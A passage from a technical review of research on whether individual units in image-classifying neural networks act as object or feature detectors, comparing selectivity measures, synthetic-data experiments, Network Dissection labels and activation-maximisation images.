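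Their main example is unit 1199 in fc6 (fc6.1199). Its precision is 0.98 because 59 of its top 60 images are monarchs, and its index is 0.92. By the 75% rule it is a monarch detector. Gale and colleagues object that these 59 images are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the data, but even a perfect monarch detector would reach only about 5%, because its top 60 can include at most 60 monarchs. The objection shows that precision over 60 images is very weak evidence about recall, but it doesn't show that this unit's recall is poor.

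The rest of the unit's activations are better evidence. Its activations for monarchs are spread over its whole range, from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39.2, and 72 monarchs do not activate it at all. More than 120,000 images activate it at least slightly, but only 1,169 of them are monarchs. A threshold just above zero therefore includes 94% of the monarchs, but about 99% of the images above it show something else. The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82.

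### What "over 99% false alarms" means

The highest maximum informedness in the study was 0.91, for another monarch unit. Gale and colleagues report that this unit had a false alarm rate above 99% at its best threshold, and that the lowest rate for any unit was 96%. These figures cannot mean that the units respond to nearly everything, because informedness is recall minus the false alarm rate, and a false alarm rate of 0.99 would limit informedness to 0.01.

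The paper defines the false alarm rate in the usual way, as a share of all the images outside the class. But its explanation of the result makes clear that the 99% is a share of the images above the threshold, or one minus precision. That share depends heavily on how rare the class is. If R is the recall, F the true false alarm rate and b the share of all images that belong to the class, then

share of above-threshold images from outside the class = F(1 − b) / [F(1 − b) + Rb]

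Take a unit with a recall of 0.90 and a true false alarm rate of 0.05, which would be respectable for a medical test:

| How common the class is | Share of above-threshold images from outside it |
|---|---|
| half of all images | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 33% |
| 1 in 581 (monarchs in this study) | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |

The unit behaves identically in every row. A unit that exceeds its threshold on 90% of monarch images would have to exceed it on only about one in 645 of the other images for half of the images above the threshold to be monarchs.

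The reported figure also seems slightly too high. With an informedness of 0.91, the false alarm rate can be at most 0.09, which is about 65,000 of the 720,295 images that are not monarchs. Even if the unit caught all 1,241 monarchs, non-monarchs would make up 98.1% of the images above the threshold. They could exceed 99% only if the class had fewer than about 655 images. Gale and colleagues also report more than 99% for fc6.1199, which has the same problem. That unit is inactive for 72 monarchs, so its recall is at most 0.94, and with an informedness of 0.82 the share can be at most about 98.7%.

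These differences are too small to affect the main argument. If 98% of the images that make a unit fire are not monarchs, its firing is poor evidence of a monarch. But the 0.91 unit still separates monarchs from other images quite well, since it responds to at least 91% of monarchs and at most 9% of other images.

A breakdown of those false alarms by class would help more in choosing between the two hypotheses than the total does. Since images from other classes made up at least 96% of the above-threshold images for every unit, this unit's actual false alarm rate must be at least about 4%, or 28,000 images. With no more than 1,300 images per class, they come from at least 22 other classes. If most were pictures of orange flowers and other butterflies, that would suggest the unit responds to a shared colour or pattern. If they were spread thinly over all 999 other classes, the unit could be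 a noisy monarch detector.

### Three "bus" units

Gale and colleagues also looked at units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors. Network Dissection uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. It compares the marked area with the area where a channel is strongly active:

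intersection over union (IoU) = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of them)

A channel counts as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it when about 8% of each one overlaps the other.

Each of the three units had the highest score for "bus" in its network. Two came from versions of GoogLeNet, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places-365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and forests. The third came from VGG-16, also trained on Places-365. ImageNet has three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so Gale and colleagues could compare the units' responses to buses with their responses to everything else.

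| Network and training data | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Class selectivity index | Precision, top 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet, Places-365 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, Places-365 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

All three units respond more to buses than to other images on average, but none reaches the 75% precision that Zhou's group required of a detector in 2015. The first unit responds three times as strongly to buses as to other images, yet none of its top 60 images is a bus. This would make sense if the unit responded to something that most buses have and some other objects have more of, such as rows of windows, but nobody has shown that this is the feature.

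The comparison is not entirely fair to Network Dissection, which scores a channel by where in an image it responds. Gale and colleagues used one label per image, and a street scene labelled "traffic light" may well contain a bus. That could explain some of the shortfall in precision for the second and third units. This explanation is less likely for the first, since Martin writes that none of its most active images contained buses.

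### How many detectors?

Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but they concede that what counts as a detector is "a terminological point". One could require perfect separation, as in the localist test, or, more moderately, a threshold at which the unit responds to most of the class and to more members than non-members. They accept that a lower standard might be defensible, but not one as low as 8% recall at perfect precision.

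Different standards can give very different counts of detectors. In Martin's digit networks, 1,403 of 3,529 units were detectors by the 75% precision rule, six separated one class perfectly from the rest, and none had a localist selectivity above 0.5, the cut-off that Bowers and colleagues used in 2014. Zhou's group also changed its own standard from 75% precision to an IoU of 0.04, and Bowers's group used cut-offs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in different papers. Martin found no gap in the distributions separating detectors from other units, and prefers to treat selectivity as a matter of degree.

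Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, found similar disagreements over face-selective units in a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. They used four criteria from neuroscience: an index like that of Morcos and colleagues, d′, and two statistical tests. The index criterion requires responses to faces to be about twice as strong as responses to other things, while d′ is the difference between the average responses divided by the spread of the responses. When they treated each position in a channel's map separately, up to 20% of positions were face-selective by the index and at most 3% by the other criteria. When they combined each channel's positions into one number, d′ gave the highest share of face-selective channels, up to 35%.

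So a claim that a network has many object detectors, or none, means little without the measure and the cut-off. But the dispute is about more than terminology. Unit fc6.1199 is inactive for 72 images of monarchs and active for well over 100,000 other images, and both facts are hard to reconcile with a unit that responds to monarchs and only monarchs.

### What a low class score leaves open

A low score for every class is evidence against a unit responding to one class, but weaker evidence against it responding to several. A unit that responded perfectly to five dog breeds would have a recall at perfect precision of zero for each breed. A researcher could merge the five classes and score them as one, but there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five classes out of 1,000, and the best-looking set will partly reflect chance. The researcher should therefore score the set on different images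 from those used to choose it.

A low class score doesn't identify a feature either. A fur unit, a polysemantic unit and a noisy dog unit could all have the same low score for every breed. Gale and colleagues say only that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more frequent in monarchs than in other classes. To identify the feature, someone has to propose one and label the images for it. Most of the same formulas then apply.

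*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which formulas can pick out the right description of a unit. Its example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds to the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
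| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

They swap the names "precision" and "recall". Precision alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". IoU, calculated here on whole images, is highest for the correct description.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests, one that removes half of the correct labels at random and one that adds extra labels. A good measure should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. One that failed was the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which is essentially the numerator of the class selectivity index. Maximum informedness would probably do poorly on the first test when the class is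 rare. For a unit with a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, removing half of the monarch labels would lower informedness at that threshold by less than 0.001.

Scores for features also depend on which features are on the list. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using records from hospital emergency departments. They treated diagnostic codes as concepts and ranked TabPFN's roughly 2,300 neurons by how much information each carried about each code. If p is the share of neurons that carry at least as much information about a code as a given neuron does, its surprisal for that code is −log(p), and

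selectivity for a code = (surprisal for that code) / (sum of its surprisals for all codes)

The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. They note that a shorter list of concepts tends to give higher scores. The ranking is also relative, so one neuron has to come first for every code, even if none carries much information about it. Among patients with a congenital malformation, the selected neuron's activation was most closely related to recent intensive-care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, so it may be responding to signs of serious illness that often accompany the diagnosis.

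A good measure and a complete list of concepts do not remove confounding. If a unit responds to fur, the images with fur may be the same as the images of its five preferred dog breeds, except for 65 clipped dogs among the 6,500 from those breeds. The unit's IoU is then 1.00 for "fur" and 0.99 for the five breeds.

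## Networks trained on data with known features

With photographs, researchers have to guess which feature the members of a class share before they can test whether a unit responds to it. They can avoid guessing by making the data themselves and choosing the feature each class shares. They then train a network on the data and look for units that respond to a single class.

### A shared block of bits

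Ella Gale, Nicolas Martin and Jeffrey Bowers took this approach in 2018, in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* Each input was a string of 500 bits, divided into ten blocks of 50, one for each class. Every input had ones throughout its class's block. The other 450 positions were random, with a third of them ones. In a miniature version with 12 bits and three classes, two members of the second class might be 0100 1111 0001 and 1000 1111 0100. The standard dataset had 500 inputs, 50 in each class.

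The networks had one hidden layer of varying size and 50 output units. For each class, a network had to learn to produce an arbitrary 50-bit pattern, half of it ones. After 45,000 passes through the data, every network classified every input correctly.

Gale, Martin and Bowers counted a hidden unit as class-selective if it passed the localist test with a gap of more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also counted units with the reverse pattern, in which one class switches the unit off. Usually 0–10% of the hidden units passed. Networks with 500 hidden units had about 20 such units, or two per class.

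A unit could pass this test by counting the 1s in one block. Suppose it has a weight of 1 on each of the block's 50 positions and 0 on all the others. Its sum is then 50 for every member of the class. For other inputs, those positions hold random bits, so the sum averages about 17, and the highest of the 450 sums would probably be about 26. The paper reports the real units' activations but not their weights, so it is unclear how closely those units resembled this one.

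### Weakening the block

The researchers then corrupted the blocks by switching some of the ones to zeros, choosing different positions for each input. For networks with 500 hidden units, this curve fitted the results closely:

number of class-selective units = 20.6 − 30.7 × √P

where P is the share of the block that they switched off. Corrupting just 10% of the block roughly halved the number, to about 11, and at around 40% there were almost none left.

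The networks still learned the classes perfectly, but without a reliable shared feature, the class-selective units disappeared. This is good evidence that such units arise when a class has a feature the network can use, and not simply because the network has to tell the classes apart.

But the strictness of the measure probably explains part of the drop. With 40% of the block switched off, each member of the class still has 30 ones in the block, while the highest count among the other inputs is about 26. A unit that counted these ones could still separate the class, but by a small margin, and a real unit would fail the test if it misclassified a single input. A more gradual measure, such as maximum informedness, would show whether the units had stopped responding more strongly to the class or still did so, but less reliably.

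Other changes to the data support the same conclusion. The networks had more class-selective units when the random part contained fewer 1s, which made the block stand out more, and when each class had fewer examples.

### Outputs and dropout

When the researchers replaced the arbitrary output patterns with one-hot outputs, which have one output unit for each class, very few class-selective units appeared in the hidden layer. They suggest that a network benefits from having a few such units somewhere, but doesn't need to develop them in the hidden layer if the output layer already provides them.

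Dropout had the opposite effect. It temporarily sets a random share of the hidden units to zero during training, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. The researchers trained between 220 and 310 networks at each level of dropout.

| Dropout | Mean number of class-selective units | Range |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 15–57 |
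| 90% | 73.8 | 0–125 |

The proposed explanation is that dropout either preserves all the information in a class-selective unit or removes all of it. With 20% dropout, a code spread over the whole layer loses a fifth of its information every time, whereas a single dedicated unit is intact 80% of the time. Duplicate units make it more likely that at least one survives, and at 90% dropout there were about seven class-selective units per class. Even so, all seven would be missing about 48% of the time, so the networks were probably relying on other units as well. Dropout made little difference at the levels people normally use, between 20% and 50%.

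### Blue skies and tanks

None of these experiments put one class's block in another class's input. Random bits almost never fill a whole block with ones, so the block and the class are confounded in these data.

A useful test would be to add the block of class 7 to an input from class 3 and keep the class 3 block intact. A unit that detects only the class 7 block should respond as it does to ordinary members of class 7, while a unit that also depends on the absence of other blocks should respond less. Scrambling the class 3 block would make the test less informative, because the block is all that defines a class and the result would be an ordinary member of class 7.

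Photographs are different, because no single feature of a picture makes something a tank. Gale, Martin and Bowers acknowledge this. A network has learned something useful if it learns that eyes indicate a face, but not if it learns that blue sky indicates a tank. They warn that distinguishing a unit that responds to blue sky from one that responds to tanks "would require careful thought" about which inputs to test.

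Their example alludes to a famous story about a military network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which disagree about whether the network detected clouds, shadows or differences in how the film was developed. It concludes that the story is probably false and grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked in the 1960s. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, comes from a real experiment, but the researchers had trained a bad network on purpose to see whether people would notice.

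### Classes with nothing in common

If class-selective units depend on shared features, they should be rare when the members of a class have nothing in common. Some psychologists expected the reverse, because a network has to distinguish similar inputs that need different responses, such as two people who look alike but have different names. One way to do so is to dedicate a unit to each.

Vankov and Bowers (2017) tested this idea in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* They first gave every random input its own random output, and found no localist units in any of 36 conditions. They then used 50 classes of ten inputs each, and varied how similar the inputs were within and between classes. They again found no localist units, even when inputs in the same class were much more alike than inputs in different classes.

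That last result seems to conflict with the block experiments, possibly because the two studies used very different cut-offs. Vankov and Bowers required a gap of at least 0.3, which would have excluded the two example units in the 2018 paper, whose gaps are about 0.12 and 0.2. Vankov and Bowers also stopped training much earlier, and Gale, Martin and Bowers found that the gaps kept growing during training.

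Vankov and Bowers did find localist units in a third experiment, which used 400 photographs of 40 people. No such units appeared when each photograph had its own output, but when all ten photographs of a person shared one output, an average of six units responded selectively to one person. They had no good explanation for the difference. Martin suggests that hairstyles, glasses or skin tone may have made some people more distinctive. The units may therefore have been detecting a face or a pair of glasses, and the experiment cannot show which because the photographs were not made with a known feature for each person.

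### Arbitrary and systematic digits

Martin suspected that the strict measure had hidden an effect and repeated the comparison with maximum informedness. In 1,080 networks trained on synthetic data, average selectivity was 0.81 when members of a class closely resembled each other and differed from the rest. It was between 0.58 and 0.65 when members of the same class were no more alike than members of different classes.

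Martin then used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made some of its classes arbitrary by randomizing their labels. One version randomly labeled every 0 and 1 as either 0 or 1. Other versions shuffled the labels of the first five or the first eight digit classes in the same way. Martin trained 30 networks on each version, each with four hidden layers and a total of 48 to 500 hidden units.

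| Digits with shuffled labels | Average maximum informedness | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.45 | 95% |
| 0 to 4 | 0.42 | 77% |
| 0 to 7 | 0.29 | 60% |

When the labels of eight digits were shuffled, most units had their highest score for 8 or 9, the two digits that kept their correct labels. Part of the fall in selectivity may come from small networks that never learned the task, which complicates the comparison. Networks with 500 hidden units learned even the last version perfectly, but those with 48 reached only 34% accuracy.

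In a further experiment, Martin made classes more systematic by choosing four pixels for each class at the top edge of the image, away from the digit, and setting them to a fixed value in every member of that class. The networks clearly used these pixels. When all ten classes had them, training took 281 passes through the data instead of 701. Only 12 of 30,231 units separated one class perfectly from all the others, and each of those that Martin shows is selective for a class with these added pixels.

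The effect on average selectivity was smaller and less regular. The average rose from 0.52 with no planted pixels to 0.57 with pixels for two classes and 0.60 for five, then fell to 0.57 for eight and 0.55 for all ten. Martin could not explain the fall.

In these networks, a unit that perfectly picks out sevens could be responding to the shape of a 7 or to four pixels in the margin. Putting the pixels for 7 above a handwritten 3 would distinguish the two, but Martin did not try this.

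The experiments also show that a network can recognise a class even if no unit prefers it. One of Martin's networks for made-up data had nine working hidden units, and four of the ten classes were not the top class of any of them. The network still classified every input correctly, presumably by combining moderate activations from several units.

### Swapping a planted feature

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, carried out the missing swap, but they examined the decisions of whole networks, not single units. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, including planes and horses, and added a different mask to each class. One kind of mask turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white, at a rate that depended on the class. Another shifted the brightness of every pixel by a random amount whose average depended on the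 class. The most extreme kind changed one pixel out of 50,176, and the position and colour of that pixel varied only slightly within a class.

They trained two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, on these pictures. Both were almost perfect on new pictures with the usual masks. The researchers then gave each class the mask of another class, which should have made little difference if the networks had relied on the objects' shapes. With the black-and-white masks and the single pixels, accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing, or below it. Accuracy below chance means that the networks were systematically choosing the class that the mask belonged to, for example by classifying a picture of a horse with the plane pixel as a plane.

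The networks did worse with no brightness mask than with the wrong one, so they seem to have depended partly on some mask being present.

Any unit in these networks that responded only to planes on the training pictures might well be a mask detector. But Malhotra and colleagues point out that their results do not rule out some encoding of shape. A hidden unit could respond to wings even if later layers did not use its output, so determining what it detects would require recording from that unit.

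### From small networks to large ones

The networks in the block experiments are tiny compared with AlexNet, and their data are much cleaner. Gale, Martin and Bowers suggest that these networks may resemble a later layer of a deep network, which receives features that earlier layers have already extracted, though they accept that real layers may not pass on anything as clean as a block of ones. They expected class-selective units in the middle and higher layers of deep networks, but not in the last hidden layer, where one-hot outputs would suppress them.

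Later results give this prediction limited support. In Martin's networks with four hidden layers, average localist selectivity rose steadily from 0.03 in the first layer to 0.10 in the last, with no sign of suppression next to the outputs. But these averages include networks trained on measurements of 150 iris flowers in three classes. That task is very easy, and it produced nearly all of Martin's perfectly separating units. Gale and colleagues found no unit in AlexNet's last three hidden layers that passed the localist test.

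The kind of input may matter as much as the size of the network. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) found that groups of units that specialise in part of a task emerge to support complex behaviour only when the input is low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers can describe most of its variation. Simple made-up data could therefore produce more specialisation than photographs.

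A major advantage of small networks is that researchers can use the weights to work out what the network computes. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) does this for several small trained networks, without recording activations, by studying how combinations of units encode features. A similar check in the block networks would be to see whether a class-selective unit's largest weights fall on the 50 positions of its block.

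Planted features are also far more consistently present than natural ones. In the standard data, every member of a class had the full block, whereas an animal's fur may be clipped, hidden or outside the picture. If natural features work like corrupted blocks, units that separate a class perfectly should be rare in networks trained on photographs, even if many units respond strongly to features that members of the class usually share.

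## Naming a unit from the images that drive it

Researchers don't put the features into ordinary photographs themselves, so they have to discover which ones a unit responds to. They collect the images that activate the unit most, or generate new ones that activate it even more, and describe what these images have in common. The description can come from a person, a fixed list of concepts or an AI model. These descriptions sometimes differ on whether a unit responds to an object or to its texture, its shape or one of its parts.

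### Descriptions written by people

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) asked online workers to describe the units of two networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other had learned 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs in the Places collection.

The researchers first found which part of each image affected a unit's activation. They covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, recorded how much the activation changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions. In the last convolutional layer, the part that affected the activation was usually about 70 pixels wide, although each position in a unit's map receives input from a region 195 pixels wide.

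Workers then saw these regions in each unit's top 60 images. They named the theme the images shared and sorted it into one of six types, ranging from simple lines and colours to whole objects and scenes. The researchers analysed the types only for units that met the 75% precision threshold, about 60% of the units in each layer. A unit for legs had a precision of 96% and one for lamps had 84%, while a unit for pool tables fell short at 70%.

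The scene network had more object units. In its last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Zhou and colleagues give no total for the ImageNet network, but 15 of its 256 units detected dogs and several more detected dog parts, such as legs.

In the scene network, a lamp or a bed is a feature rather than a class, because the training labels name only scenes. The number of units that responded to an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene types for which that object was the best clue (0.84) than with how often the object appeared (0.54). The network therefore seems to have developed units for features that helped it separate its classes. The ImageNet network is harder to interpret because 120 of its classes are dogs, so a dog unit could be responding to those classes or to a feature that dogs share.

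Even "lamp" may be too broad a name. Six units in the scene network detected lamps, each preferring a particular type, and nine detected people of different sizes or doing different things.

The score is based on only 60 images, so it leaves out a unit's weaker responses, and workers never saw lamps that failed to activate a lamp unit. The task also didn't compare descriptions that fit equally well. If all 60 images show furry dogs, "dogs" and "fur" both have a precision of 100%, and the unit's name depends on which word the worker thinks of.

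### Labels for every pixel

Asking people about every unit of every network takes a lot of work. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead scored units against images that people had already annotated. Their collection, Broden, combines five datasets and covers 1,197 concepts: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, with some overlap between these groups.

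For each channel, Network Dissection finds the activation threshold that only 0.5% of positions across all images exceed. It then enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image and calculates its overlap score (IoU) with each concept, adding up the pixels over all images. The concept with the highest score becomes the channel's label if that score exceeds 0.04.

This cut-off is stricter for common concepts than it looks. If a concept covers a share c of all pixels, where c is above 0.5%, a channel can score at most 0.005/c, even if its active area lies entirely inside the concept. Every pixel in Broden has one of the 11 colour labels, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, and a channel can score at most about 0.055 for it. If a colour covered more than 12.5% of the pixels, no channel could reach 0.04 for it, however well the channel detected that colour.

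An extended version of the work, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compares the layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes. It counts the units whose human-written descriptions a further group of raters accepted:

| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Texture units | Object units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 19 (33%) | 2 (4%) |
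| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 53 (42%) | 22 (17%) |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64 (26%) | 109 (44%) |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 72 (28%) | 127 (49%) |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 23 (12%) | 114 (59%) |

The percentages are shares of the units with an accepted description. Object units first outnumber texture units in the third layer, and by the fifth there are about five object units for every texture unit.

Network Dissection's labels were least reliable for textures. In conv5, raters accepted its labels for 75% of the object units but only 39% of the texture units. Raters and the algorithm also named some units differently. For one unit in conv4, raters wrote "windows" and the algorithm chose "chequered". For another, raters wrote "horizontal lines" and the algorithm chose "crosswalk", so people don't always prefer the name of an object.

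Broden cannot show whether the first of these units responds to windows or to a chequered pattern, because none of its images has both labels. The street scenes are labelled for windows but not for textures. The texture labels come from a separate collection of pictures, in which one label covers the whole image. The unit's scores for "window" and "chequered" therefore come from different images.

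A limited vocabulary also causes errors. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. It may also get the name of the nearest concept in Broden. One unit in GoogLeNet was active for white ellipsoids as well as jet aircraft, which suggests that it responds to a pale, rounded shape rather than to aircraft specifically.

Bau and colleagues tested whether any unit would match some concept simply because there were so many to choose from. They replaced the 256 units of conv5 with 256 random mixtures of them, which contain exactly the same information, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The matches therefore depend on the network's actual units, although this does not show that each match has the right name.

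Retraining also suggests that many units with object names depend on an appearance that other things share. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, continued its training on scenes and tracked the labels of 256 units. The labels of 117 units changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. The old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or colour in 96 of these cases, but were similar types of object in only 13. Retraining changes the weights, so this does not prove that the dog unit originally responded to something white and flowing.

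### When a list stands for one property

A unit that responds to several objects needs a longer label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the overlap score but let labels combine up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The search starts with single concepts, extends the ten best labels by one concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. Mu and Andreas applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another network trained on scenes. The average score of the best label rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

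Longer labels can correct a misleading name. One unit's one-concept label was "bullring", which had a score of 0.05. Its ten-concept label had a score of 0.17 and included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, or to something most of them have.

Another unit's label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects have little to do with each other, but Mu and Andreas looked at the images and concluded that the unit detects vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could not find this answer.

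A made-up example shows how such a list arises. Suppose an image collection contains 1,000 regions of equal size with vertical rails, and the unit is active in exactly these. Of these, 300 are on cradles, 300 on fire escapes, 200 on buses and 200 on other things, such as balconies. Another 200 cradle regions, 100 fire-escape regions and 300 bus regions in the collection have no rails.

| Label | Regions with the label | Active regions among them | IoU |
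|---|---|---|---|
| cradle | 500 | 300 | 0.25 |
| cradle OR fire escape | 900 | 600 | 0.46 |
| cradle OR fire escape OR bus | 1,400 | 800 | 0.50 |
| vertical rails | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Each added object raises the score, so the search keeps adding objects. The errors of the three-object label suggest that the unit responds to rails. The unit is inactive in 600 regions that the label covers, because they have no rails, and active in 200 regions that the label misses, because they have rails. A researcher can learn more from inspecting these 800 regions than from the score.

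Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units in this way. They judged that 88 (69%) responded to something meaningful and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. Twenty-eight of the 88 were like the rails unit, with unrelated words in their labels but similar images. Someone who read only the labels might have counted these as polysemantic too, which would raise the polysemantic share to 53%.

The same doubt applies to a study of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) drew 500 images of simple coloured shapes and counted which features appeared in the 30 that activated each neuron most. One neuron responded most to circles, squares and the colour pink, and they treat this as evidence that it represents several concepts at once. But it might respond to circles and squares because both are compact, filled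 shapes. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, while a triangle fills only 50%. Drawings that varied area and outline separately would test this.

Some combinations of concepts will fit a unit well by chance, because 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them give about 12 billion possible labels of length three. Allowing more concepts also cannot lower the best score on the images used for the search. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the usual operators never mark a region that none of the label's concepts marks, so if nobody had labelled balconies, no combination could cover their rails.

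Most of these labels also describe only the top 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) replaces the single threshold with a lower and an upper one, so a unit can have separate labels for its strong and moderate responses. All these methods need images with marked regions. *CoSy* (2024) notes that Network Dissection and combined labels are mainly suited to convolutional units.

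### Images generated to activate a unit

Activation maximisation needs neither a list of concepts nor a set of photographs. A program starts with random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It then shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. The target is

x* = the image x for which a(x) is highest

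where a(x) is the activation. Without further constraints, the result is usually a noisy pattern that people cannot interpret. Researchers therefore reward images for looking natural, or have a second network, an image generator, draw them.

These additions make the pictures easier to read but can bring confounding back. A generator trained on images where fur appears mainly on animals will tend to produce whole animals, even if the unit responds only to fur. The picture would then include a head and legs that contribute nothing to the activation.

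A single best image also doesn't show what the unit ignores. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, illustrate this with two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain angle and width only if the light and dark bands are in the right places, while a complex cell responds wherever the bands fall. In practice, a complex cell is likely to respond slightly more strongly to one position than to the others, so activation maximisation produces the same kind of striped patch for both kinds of cell.

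Cadena and colleagues instead generate several images at once and make them as different as possible. Their program maximises

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term rewards high activation. P(xᵢ) is the probability of an image according to a model of natural images, so the second term rewards natural-looking ones. In the third term, d measures how much two images differ in the layer before the unit, and the term uses only the most similar pair. The average difference would work less well, because it could be high even if the images formed two tight groups far apart. The researchers raise λ as far as they can while the average activation stays above 90% of its maximum.

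In VGG-19, an ImageNet network, this revealed units that looked like texture detectors and others that looked like shape detectors. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background. The grid could move or rotate and the background could be any colour, but the spacing and colour of the lines had to stay roughly the same. Another responded to a circular form in the lower half of the area the unit covers. The form's colour and size could vary, but not its position.

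Two measurements support the distinction between texture detectors and shape detectors. For the first, the researchers generated a larger image and tried to make every crop of it activate the unit. This worked well for texture detectors but not for shape detectors, which need a certain structure in a certain place. For the second, they averaged pairs of the generated images. The averages still activated shape detectors strongly, but averaging blurred the texture detectors' patterns and lowered those units' activation. Across many layers, units that scored high on one measurement tended to score low on the other.

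Whether a network has such texture detectors in its early layers depends partly on its design. Cadena and colleagues found almost none in the early layers of ResNet-50, although it had learned the same classes. Units in a copy of VGG-19 with random weights tolerated much less variation, so VGG-19 must have acquired most of this tolerance in training.

For a unit that prefers five dog breeds, the method could show whether the activation stays high when everything except the fur changes. But Cadena and colleagues applied it only to early and middle layers, where units cover small parts of an image. They chose the 90% limit by looking at the results, and the images do not show what the unit responds to at half its maximum activation. The program may also miss variations that the unit tolerates.

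### What raters see in generated images

Gale and colleagues tested whether people can identify AlexNet's units from generated images. An image generator produced 100 pictures for each of 3,299 units. Five or six paid volunteers looked at each set and said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was. The volunteers had been trained to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture.

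| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name matches the top image's class | Name matches the top class by selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The last two columns cover only the units with at least 80% "yes" answers. For these units, the raters also agreed on the name in 80% to 97% of cases, depending on the layer. Under 5% of the units in conv5 and fc6 therefore had a consistent object name.

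Each output unit stands for a known class, so these units can be used to check the method. Raters recognised an object for only 59% of them, so the method misses many units that do respond to a class. Scaling up the conv5 and fc6 figures in proportion would still give only about 7% and 5%.

These low figures are evidence against object detectors in the hidden layers but not against feature detectors, since even a perfect fur unit should have received a "no". In 2015, workers could answer "blue" or "vertical lines", which probably explains much of the difference from the 60% of units that passed then, but not all of it. Gale and colleagues found a consistent object name for about 11 units in conv5, whereas the 2015 workers found 15 units for dogs alone in the same layer of a network with the same design. The 2015 workers saw real photographs, in which dogs are easier to recognise.

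Unit 183 in conv5 shows how far the methods can diverge. All the raters saw an object in its generated images, and the agreed name was "dogs". The photograph that activated it most was a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest selectivity index was "monitor".

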